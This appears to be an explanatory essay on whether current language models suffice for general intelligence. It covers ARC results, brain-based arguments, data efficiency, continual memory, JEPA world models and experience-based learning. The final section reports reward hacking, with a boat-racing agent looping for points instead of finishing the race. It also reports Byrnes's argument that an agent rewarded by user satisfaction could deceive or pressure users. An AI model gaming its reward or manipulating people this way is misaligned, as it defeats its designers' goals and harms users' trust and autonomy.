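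*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had warned that ARC might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It discussed systems that know more than an educated adult but fail ARC. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, passes ARC but still has trouble with ordinary requests.

Chollet does not treat a high score as proof of general intelligence. When o3 broke the record in 2024, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In late 2025, ARC Prize had "New ideas still needed" on its website. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, and Knoop said the evidence was lacking. Chollet is pursuing a different approach at a company that combines deep learning with program synthesis.

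ARC Prize plans to release a new version of its test every year through version five, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Case and Danger describe version four as a test of open-ended innovation.

### What a beaten test can tell us

Scores on a new version will probably start low whether or not the current recipe is near its limit, because ARC Prize chooses tasks that existing models fail. How long each version lasts is more informative. The first lasted five years, until o3. Opus 5 passed 90 per cent on the second within 16 months of the test's release, and Astra, using the Provider Adapter, nearly completed the third just over five months after that test's release. This acceleration could come from better general reasoning or from laboratories getting better at preparing for ARC, and we can't tell which from the trend alone.

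Language models that answered directly improved from 0 to only 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 as pretraining scale increased 10,000-fold. Over that range, larger scale without changes in method was not enough for models to acquire this ability. But Greenblatt's result suggests that scale had supplied much of the raw ability, which became visible only when the model could make many attempts and check them.

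The ARC results give much less support to the case for replacing the core architecture. Supporters of that case would expect the weakness to persist until a new architecture appeared, but frontier models overcame it with reasoning training, test-time compute and better memory. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the designs of their latest models, so they could have changed the architecture without disclosing it. The published alternatives, including the recursive models, still score far below frontier models on ARC-AGI-2.

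To separate general learning from the effects of practice, someone would have to write games in an unfamiliar format, choose which to use before trying any on a model, and test frontier systems before the format became public. ARC Prize could do this with its next version if it stopped selecting games for being hard for AI.

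## The comparison with the human brain

Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for how much experience a learner needs, and by that standard people are far ahead of language models. People can learn the ARC games without practising on similar ones, and they learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a model is trained on. Some researchers conclude that a much better learning method must exist, since human brains already use one. But the brain's advantage could also come from a head start provided by evolution, a larger network or a different kind of data.

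### From a small genome to an undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes starts his case for an undiscovered method with the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one bit per synapse would take 25,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome is therefore too small to store what adults know, and Byrnes concludes that evolution supplied a fairly simple algorithm for learning it.

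Byrnes locates that algorithm in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units with around six layers each. The units all learn in more or less the same way, starting from random connections. This one design can learn any trade. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, and life on the savannah did not select for the ability to build computers or rockets. A person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot can operate it much better within hours, without a redesigned brain. Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which was created by children who had not grown up with a grammatical language.

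Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes says that anyone with a complete and correct theory could turn it into a program with human abilities, but the existing simulations are toy models. He infers that no one has yet discovered the cortex's algorithm.

Byrnes's claim about hardware is more speculative. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at an idealised 10^15 operations a second each, could do that in 23 days. A commenter under the essay estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which would cost about $200,000. At that price, Byrnes's figure comes to about $13,000.

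The brain proves that a physical system can learn this way, but not that the method is simple or would run efficiently on a chip. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) emphasises the diversity of brain cells, which makes a simple core less plausible. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate one cortical neuron closely. Byrnes answers that much of this detail may be irrelevant. For example, engineers model a transistor with 22 parameters, although it serves only as an on/off switch in a computer.

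### What readers of the essay replied

A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex and transformers do roughly the same thing, building a large predictive model of the world. On this view, the brain is an argument for extending existing language models, because they lack counterparts to its other regions and developers could add these. In reply to a similar suggestion, Byrnes said that AI researchers already know about the useful parts outside the cortex, such as learning from reward, and use them where they help. There is no accepted theory of the cortex, so nobody can say which view is right.

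Another commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does, which suggests that they share a bottleneck. Someone else replied that the whole approach might be the bottleneck.

Researchers have looked for the brain's advantage in its learning rule, with little success. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, notes that the many biologically plausible rules proposed since 1949 all do worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that GPT-4 might have a better learning algorithm than people do.

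One sceptic pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the algorithm. That fits Byrnes's claim that the algorithm is undiscovered, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone will find it soon. Byrnes guesses it will take 5 to 25 years. He expects quick progress once someone understands the outline, because about 100,000 papers already describe the details.

Ryan Greenblatt objected that a weak version of the new method should come first. He wrote that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took years to develop. He expects someone to use a similar method on a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also thinks developers could combine the new method with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Another commenter added that evolution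 works by small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful by itself. Byrnes replied that a partial version could be useful to an animal without doing anything a language model can't already do.

### Counting words and counting bytes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay that defends current methods, lists recent training sets for open models that range from about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. By Patel's estimate, those models are trained on 75,000 to 200,000 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads by adulthood.

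Yann LeCun argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. He has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10^14 bytes through vision, roughly as much as all the text on the public internet. The estimate assumes 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying one byte a second. In slides from 2024, he used ten bytes a second, which gives 10^15.

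Measurements that Kristin Koch and colleagues made on guinea-pig retinas in 2006 support the lower figure. They suggest about ten bits a second per fibre, slightly more than a byte. A four-year-old has received about 9 × 10^13 bytes of visual data, allowing for the overlap between the two eyes. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes per token, takes up about 8 × 10^13 bytes.

| What one counts | Person | Language model | Comparison |
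|---|---|---|---|
| Language up to adulthood, in tokens | 200 million | 15 to 40 trillion | Model has 75,000 to 200,000 times as much |
| Vision up to age 4 against stored text, in bytes | 9 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^13 | About equal |
| Vision up to age 12 against compressed text, in bytes | 3 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^13 | Child has 15 times as much |

But raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this count, a child who watches rain on a window for one minute takes in about 90 megabytes, more than the text of a hundred novels. Successive moments of vision are very similar, whereas writers select and condense what goes into a text. The comparison also leaves out the images that many frontier models train on.

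Blind people provide better evidence. Byrnes, in a reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, estimates that vision supplies over 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. Large amounts of visual data therefore can't be what makes people intelligent. Some contact with the physical world might still be necessary, since blind children also touch things, move around and notice the results of their actions.

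### Does evolution count as pretraining?

Patel argues that evolution did not train the brain in advance, because the genome is far too small to hold trained weights, which take up terabytes in a frontier model. He thinks evolution did something more like choosing the settings and the training objective. On that view, a newborn can fairly be compared with a network that starts from random weights.

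That rules out an inherited store of facts, but the brain could still inherit a head start in learning, because a short set of rules can specify a great deal of useful wiring. Some standard artificial networks can be compressed by several orders of magnitude and still perform nearly as well as the fully trained version. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a related experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026). Before showing a transformer any text, they trained it on about 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple rules. The model then learned from ordinary data 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this earlier training. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text. So training without any words can help a model learn language, though this gain is tiny compared with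 a 100,000-fold difference in data.

Patel's second answer, which I find stronger, is that evolution can't explain why a model that has finished pretraining still needs so much practice to learn each new skill. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. A model can pick up a new notation from a single example in its prompt, as defenders of current methods point out, but it keeps the notation only while the example stays in the prompt. Teaching it the notation by changing its weights takes much more data.

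Driving is the usual example. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves. The teenager also has 16 years of other experience, so the two figures aren't comparable. As a fairer test, Byrnes suggests giving a general learning algorithm 18 years in virtual worlds, books and videos, then 30 hours at the wheel. He says no existing algorithm would pass. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current car computer. Nobody has run either test.

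### How much a bigger network would help

The brain may also learn from less data because it is bigger. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law shows how much data a larger model can save:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a developer splits compute optimally between the two, the term for parameters is about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the error. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, because the gap to be explained is thousands of times larger.

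The calculation is sound if the law holds that far outside the range of the experiments. But the law concerns prediction error, and even language models from 2022 predicted the next token better than people can, so a model doesn't need trillions of tokens to match a person at that task. To find out how much text a model needs for the things people do well, researchers have to train one on about as much text as a person encounters and test it.

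### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have trained language models on limited amounts of text. The "Strict" track allows fewer than 100 million words and the "Strict-Small" track fewer than 10 million, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Entrants may go through the text up to ten times, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) states that there is no limit on compute.

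In the first year's findings, Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning models, which were modified transformers, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting easier material first, as one might with a child, but this mostly brought little improvement. One of the main tests, BLiMP, checks grammar by measuring whether a model assigns more probability to the correct sentence in a nearly identical pair, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps".

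The 2024 winner was a transformer that learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. In their report on that year's findings, Michael Hu and colleagues also found a strong relationship between an entry's training compute and its average performance. No entry in the track that combined text and images beat the organisers' own baselines. This doesn't support the idea that visual data is the missing ingredient, though still pictures with captions are a poor imitation of what a child sees. In 2025 the Strict-Small winner on language tasks was a model that adjusted which words it hid as training went on. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 contest adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

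These results show that a transformer doesn't need trillions of words to learn grammar. Much of the apparent gap between children and models in this skill exists because developers had plenty of text and little reason to use less. The models did get help that a child doesn't. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39 per cent of the text in the first contest was of a kind that children plausibly encounter, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. The contest is also weak evidence about reasoning or learning a job, and a model that scores well on BLiMP is far less capable than a 12-year-old.

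Developers can also get more out of a fixed amount of text. Repeating the same data up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new data. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those it had already seen, then added the new documents to its training data. Their main models, with 3 and 6 billion parameters, got up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. This method uses extra compute to make up for scarce data, so it would not lead to the gaming-card system that Byrnes expects.

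### Why a long context is not lasting learning

Critics of language models cite continual learning more often than any other difference from people. A new employee who hears that a client wants short reports will still remember it a month later, and after a year will have a feel for what clients want. A language model with frozen weights can follow the same instruction only while the instruction is in its context window.

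A larger context window postpones the problem. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens would hold about 500 hours of a person's language, or a month of waking life. An AI agent that writes 100 tokens a second would fill that window in under three hours. With ordinary attention, the computation per token also rises as the window fills. A person condenses experience into habits and general ideas, and can usually use them without going back over the original experiences.

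Developers could update the weights after every session, but this tends to cause catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many skills, so changes that help with new material can damage old abilities. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the damage but takes more compute. Companies do this retraining centrally when they produce a new version, and every customer gets the same model.

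### Memories that change during use

Test-time training treats the text a model is reading as training data. The model predicts each stretch of text, then updates some of its weights based on its errors before continuing. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied this to a transformer whose attention covers only recent tokens. They also trained its starting weights so that these updates would work well.

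The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew, their predictions improved at the same rate as with full attention, while those of Mamba 2, a state-space model, did not. At 128,000 tokens, the method was 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But full attention was far better at finding a specific detail in a long text, because the method's updates lose details while keeping the gist.

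Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the turn of 2025, gives the model a separate small network as its memory. This network learns to link a key, which represents what the model might look up later, to a value, which represents the content. At each token the software makes two updates:

S_new = η·S_old − θ·(gradient of the memory's error)

M_new = (1 − α)·M_old + S_new

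M stands for the memory's weights, and S for a running measure of surprise. If the memory already predicts the value correctly, the gradient is near zero and the weights barely change. A surprising token changes them more. η sets how much of that surprise carries over to the following tokens, and α sets how fast old content fades. The largest models in the main language tests had 760 million parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans could handle contexts of more than 2 million tokens, and that a small version beat much larger models, including GPT-4, at reasoning about facts scattered through long documents.

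Later in 2025, Behrouz and other colleagues extended the idea in *Nested Learning*, which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In their architecture, Hope, some blocks of weights change often and others rarely, so recent details need not overwrite older knowledge. With up to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, Hope did slightly better than Titans and clearly better than a standard transformer on common language tests.

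These models are all much smaller than frontier systems, and the published comparisons don't establish that the advantage would last at a thousand times the compute. Test-time training and Titans also mainly solve a narrower problem than a new employee does, because they compress one long text into weights and the memory normally starts afresh with the next. Hope's slowly changing blocks come closer to lasting learning, but nobody has shown that they can learn from months of work without damaging earlier skills. If one of these methods succeeds at full scale, it could count as an extension, since Tandon and colleagues kept an almost standard transformer.

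### Retrieval and notes in practice

Commercial systems mostly retain new information without changing any weights. They write notes to files, search those files later and condense old parts of a conversation. This can be enough for work that lasts hours. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only when software managed its memory.

Retrieval is worse at replacing experience. A file can record that a customer dislikes phone calls, but not the judgement a salesperson gains from making a thousand calls. The system also has to search when it needs to, and use terms that match what it wrote. In early 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested models on questions that shared almost no words with the relevant passage. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent on short texts to 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures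 are out of date, but the test shows why a large context window may provide less usable memory than its size suggests.

For many jobs, the gap may not matter much. Patel points out that a company can spread the cost of very inefficient training over billions of sessions if the tasks are common enough to train for in advance. He expects more difficulty with jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, such as software engineering, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that models could automate jobs rapidly even if they remained 100 times less data-efficient than people, because running another copy of a trained model may cost much less than a salary.

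One commenter on that essay thinks that the ingredients for continual learning already exist but that there is no clear path to using them in frontier models. The commenter expects laboratories to scale up a working prototype within a year of its appearance, as they did with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2025. The clearest sign of success would be an AI system that gets steadily better at one job over six months of ordinary use, without a new version from its developer.

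## World models, learning from experience and symbolic hybrids

Some well-known researchers no longer expect language models to acquire the missing abilities and have left the large laboratories to build something else. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks language models learn to predict the wrong thing. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, thinks they learn from the wrong source, because human text mostly contains what people already know. François Chollet and Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, want neural networks to work with explicit programs or concepts. Each programme has prototypes or builds on earlier systems, so its claims can be compared with what language models already do.

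### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun still called large language models a dead end in July 2026. According to *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026), he regards text as already highly compressed, so predicting it requires a model of how people communicate. Predicting a video, by contrast, requires knowing that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a sofa. But a model that predicts every pixel wastes capacity on details such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree.

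LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore predicts embeddings. In the version that controls robots, it has an encoder E and a predictor P:

e_t = E(x_t)

ê_(t+1) = P(e_t, a_t)

loss = ‖ê_(t+1) − e_(t+1)‖² + λR

Here x_t is the image at time t, a_t is the robot's action, and ê_(t+1) is the predicted embedding of the next image. The first part of the loss is the prediction error. Minimizing this error alone can lead to collapse, where the encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers, so the predictor is always right but the embedding contains no information.

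The term R is meant to prevent this. One recent version, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto many random directions and penalises the model unless they follow a bell curve along each one. Constant embeddings have no spread, so they incur a large penalty. Another solution is to train the encoder first, freeze it, and then train only the predictor.

A trained model can plan without any reward. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, describe the usual procedure:

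1. The system encodes the current image and an image of the goal.
2. It samples many possible sequences of actions.
3. The predictor works out where each sequence would lead.
4. The system scores each sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted embedding and the goal's embedding.
5. It samples new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats this several times.
6. It carries out the start of the winning sequence and, where the task requires it, looks again and makes a new plan.

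### What JEPA models have done

Meta tested the method on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The model has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of video, according to *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), an article on the Italian site TuttoTech. Meta's researchers then trained a predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting model completed 65 to 80 per cent of its pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no data. It also planned up to 30 times as fast as Nvidia's Cosmos, which predicts the video itself.

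V-JEPA 2 did not have to work out for itself that it should grasp an object before moving it, because people supplied the intermediate goals. It did worse in a simulated kitchen that was new to it, where Song and colleagues measured success rates of 15.6 per cent at reaching for objects and 34.4 per cent at placing them. The model used only 62 hours of robot data, but it also used a million hours of video, which is more than the combined waking hours of ten 16-year-olds. It is therefore not yet evidence that JEPA learns from as little experience as a person does.

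The same encoder is good at interpreting video. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the encoder recognised movements with 77.3 per cent accuracy on a standard test. On a harder test of predicting what a cook will do next, its recall within five guesses was 39.7 per cent.

Systems built on language models control robots too. In 2025 Physical Intelligence described π0.5, which adds robot actions to a model trained on images and text. Robots running it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The tests are too different to show which approach is ahead. The two can also be combined, as when Meta connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. Used that way, V-JEPA 2 extends current methods.

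Unlike V-JEPA 2, which is large, the model in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) has only 15 million parameters. It learns its encoder and predictor together from raw images, and Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU* reports that it trained on one GPU in a few hours. It compresses each image to 192 numbers, which allows it to plan in 0.98 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier model, DINO-WM. Its reported success rate was 86 to 96 per cent on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. According to 鉅亨網's *楊立昆對了？*, a Taiwanese news report, researchers could read the positions of objects from its embeddings, and a measure of its surprise rose when an object jumped to a new place. The limits listed in the same report include planning only about five steps ahead and a lack of tests outside simulation.

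Song and colleagues got much lower scores when they retrained LeWorldModel and its rivals with the public code, on the same data and with the same planning settings. These are percentages of successful attempts:

| Model | Pushing the T-shaped block | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 59.4 | 28.1 |
| DINO-WM | 65.6 | 62.3 |
| JEPA-WMs | 68.8 | 64.6 |
| LaLa-World | 81.2 | 72.1 |

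LeWorldModel scored only 24 per cent on two simple navigation tasks. This fits another limitation described in the Taiwanese report, that forcing embeddings into a bell curve can hurt performance in simple environments. Different settings may explain some of the gap between the two sets of results. But the other three models all start from image encoders already trained on large collections of pictures, so scale seems to help JEPA models too.

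LaLa-World, the best of the four, uses a language model with 800 million parameters as its predictor. Song and colleagues describe every action in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so that one predictor can learn from several kinds of robot and from captioned video. LaLa-World planned about as well as a diffusion model that used the same data and image encoder, but it planned 13.9 times as fast and needed a sixth of the training compute. LeCun's objective did well in this comparison, though the predictor was a language model, which is part of the approach he wants to replace.

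Longer plans are also difficult because there are so many possible sequences of moves. A robot with five possible moves at each step has 3,125 ways to make five moves in a row, but about 95 trillion ways to make twenty. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses several JEPA models that predict different distances ahead. The top model plans towards the final goal in large steps, and each predicted result becomes a subgoal for the model below. With V-JEPA 2, people chose the subgoals. If the top model split the twenty moves into four stages of five, the lower model would have only 4 × 3,125 = 12,500 sequences to consider.

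### The model that beat one 660 times larger

On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University posted a study that got far more attention. The French site Numerama reported that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). The 660 figure is correct, but the study measured something narrower than the report suggests.

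*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) measures how closely a text model's embeddings agree with those of an image model. The hypothesis is that different networks converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. It is influential but disputed (Mineault, 2026, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*). The main test uses 1,024 images and their captions. For each image, it finds the ten most similar images according to DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and the ten captions most similar to that image's caption according to the text model. It then counts how many of the ten captions belong to the ten images.

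| Text model | Items shared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| JEPA, 109 million parameters | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 1.54 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1.51 |
| CLIP's text encoder, trained on pairs of images and text | 1.24 |
| Same network and texts as the JEPA, but predicting the next token | 1.11 |
| Chance | 0.10 |

The small model therefore beat one 660 times larger by about a third of an item out of ten. The test doesn't involve predicting events, planning or answering questions, and an encoder like this can't write a sentence. Agreement with DINOv2 is also only one way to judge how well a model represents the world, though the small model kept its lead when several other image models were used instead. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024, so the comparison leaves out current frontier models.

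The comparison with the larger models also depends on the small model's training text. JEPA training needs pairs of texts that describe the same scene. For each web image, Balestriero and LeCun used the original text and two descriptions by an automatic captioner, which was built on the language model Llama 3 and took the image as input. In a smaller experiment, replacing the captioner's descriptions with a paraphrase of the original text reduced agreement from 1.07 items to 0.60. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their results against the large language models rely on the captioner's texts. The result is also sensitive to training settings, because the model from a fourth run with a different weight on SIGReg shared only 1.21 items, fewer than Qwen2.5.

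The comparison that changes only the objective is much more informative. With the same network and texts, the JEPA shared 1.84 items and next-token prediction shared 1.11. Next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach a given level of agreement. The JEPA's advantage doesn't seem to come simply from knowing which texts belonged together. When Balestriero and LeCun gave the next-token model pairs of captions of the same image in a smaller experiment, it hardly improved. The objective therefore matters a great deal for this purpose, but these results don't establish whether the same holds for reasoning or for predicting the effects of actions, and their theory doesn't cover the JEPA models that plan.

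Balestriero and LeCun prove that JEPA models trained separately on images and on text learn the same embedding up to a rotation, if each model's training pairs are two views of one scene. The proof assumes that the best solution is unique up to rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, argues that this assumption fails for such pairs.

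To see why, suppose the world has three equally likely scenes and an encoder gives each scene one number. The first encoder assigns 1, 0 and −1, and the second assigns 1, −2 and 1. Two views of the same scene always get the same number, so both encoders have zero prediction error. Neither has collapsed, yet their numbers are uncorrelated (1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 = 0), and no rotation or rescaling would make them agree. The theorem can also apply to pairs of different but related scenes, but it then assumes that the solution is unique, which the experiments don't establish.

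*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) gives counterexamples for the kind of bell-curve penalty used in the experiments. In these cases, the best solution keeps irrelevant detail because that detail makes the embeddings look more like a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun had said that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs work better.

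### Maps inside language models

LeCun's argument holds only if there is a good alternative to next-token predictors and those predictors are poor at forming models of the world. The evidence on the second point is mixed.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model was not given the board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent for a probe of an untrained model. When they altered the activity to represent a disc as flipped, the model's choice of legal moves changed to match, which shows that the model had formed a representation of the board and was using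 it.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tried something similar with street directions in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on routes between points in New York, and the models almost always gave legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the turns implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some with impossible orientations. Because of this flaw, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent when detours closed 1 per cent of the streets.

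Differences in training data explain the gap between the Othello and street-map results better than an inability of transformers to learn a city's layout. The Othello games consisted of random legal moves, which reach a wide variety of positions, while the worst street maps came from models trained on efficient routes. Models trained on random walks through the city recovered a much more accurate map.

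JEPA has the same weakness. In May 2026 David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that under certain conditions a JEPA recovers the true variables behind an image, such as an object's position. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes their test with a simulated two-jointed arm. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from goal-directed movements, which covered only a narrow range of positions, R² never exceeded 0.5. Broad exploration seems to matter for both kinds of model, and changing the architecture doesn't remove the need for it.

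The distinction between language models and world models may also be less sharp than LeCun suggests. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A language model fits that definition if the state is the text so far and the only possible action is to add a token, which makes it a very restricted case of a world model. Researchers have already tried intermediate steps, such as predicting several tokens at once, a summary of the coming text, or the model's own next internal state. But each step towards JEPA loses some advantage of language modelling. Text is abundant and needs no labels, while a robot's world model needs recordings that show which action caused which change. The transformer also suits a finite vocabulary better than continuous quantities.

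This argument is right about the definition, but it doesn't show that text is a sufficient state. If nobody has described how a particular cup will tip when a gripper touches its rim, a longer text will not contain it. The case for language models as world models is stronger for problems that words or symbols can capture. For instance, GPT-6 Astra wrote down compact rules for unfamiliar ARC games as it played them, and those rules are a world model by any reasonable standard.

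Other companies still build world models that generate pixels, and this route to replacing language models also depends on scaling. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that an agent can move through, but Transformer reports that its worlds last only a few minutes and allow little beyond walking and jumping. Oliver Cameron, who heads the start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that current world models are at roughly the level of GPT-2. By Transformer's account, a step like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take far more data, and useful data, such as first-person video of everyday tasks, is much scarcer than text. Start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

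### Learning without human examples

Silver's programme changes where the data come from. It builds on AlphaZero's loop between search and learning. For each board position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, and training reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p

where z is the actual result of the game (1, 0 or −1), π is the share of the search that went to each move, and the sum runs over all moves. (The full formula has a small extra penalty on large weights.) Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search spends 480 of its 800 simulations on it. The target for that move becomes 60 per cent.

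AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to search through possible moves. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of what follows each move and matched AlphaZero's strength at Go, chess and shogi. World models and learning from experience therefore work well together, and LeCun's long-term plan includes both.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a similar approach should take over from imitation generally. They say that high-quality human data is running out in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They want agents that

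- learn over months or years, instead of in short separate conversations;
- act through computers, sensors and instruments as well as through text;
- get their rewards from measurable effects in the world, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer;
- reason in whatever form works best, which might not be human language.

Silver and Sutton note that an agent trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theological terms, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. To go beyond the thought it was trained on, an agent has to test its ideas against the world and discard the ones that fail.

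Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the essay and aims to do without human data. When Transformer profiled it in 2026, it had no product and seemed unlikely to have one for some time. So the best results behind the programme are still those of AlphaZero and its relatives, in domains with exact rules. Silver is betting that the learning method will transfer to other domains, even though skill at chess does not transfer to Othello or protein folding.

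Learning from scratch is much harder outside games. In Go, two players who move at random will still finish the game and one will win, so they have a result to learn from at the start. But if a task has 20 steps with ten options at each, and only one sequence works, an agent that acts at random succeeds once in 10^20 attempts. Reasoning models avoid this problem because pretraining already lets them succeed sometimes.

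Language models can already do some of what Silver wants. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one pretrained model both invent programming problems and solve them, with no human-written problems. For each problem it invented, the model received a reward of 1 minus its own success rate, so a problem it solved a quarter of the time scored 0.75. Problems it always or never solved scored zero. The trained model did better on mathematics and coding than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human examples. Because it had first been pretrained on a great deal of human text, the result supports adding self-play to pretraining but doesn't show that the text is unnecessary.

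### Rewards outside games

An agent playing a game gets an exact score. Elsewhere, somebody has to decide what to reward, and agents are very good at finding ways to score without doing what the designer wanted. In OpenAI's early days, its researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In a hospital or a power grid, an agent would have many more ways to score without doing its job, and the results would be much worse.

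Silver and Sutton propose combining many measurements into a reward that the user can adjust. For someone who wants to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. A neural network would set how much each measurement counts, and the user's feedback would correct that network over time. This is better than a fixed reward because a person can notice that something has gone wrong, but the correction works only while the user can see what the agent is doing. Steven Byrnes replied in a 2025 essay that this approach leaves the basic problem unsolved. If the agent's ultimate reward is the user's satisfaction, a sufficiently capable agent can do well by deceiving or pressuring the user.

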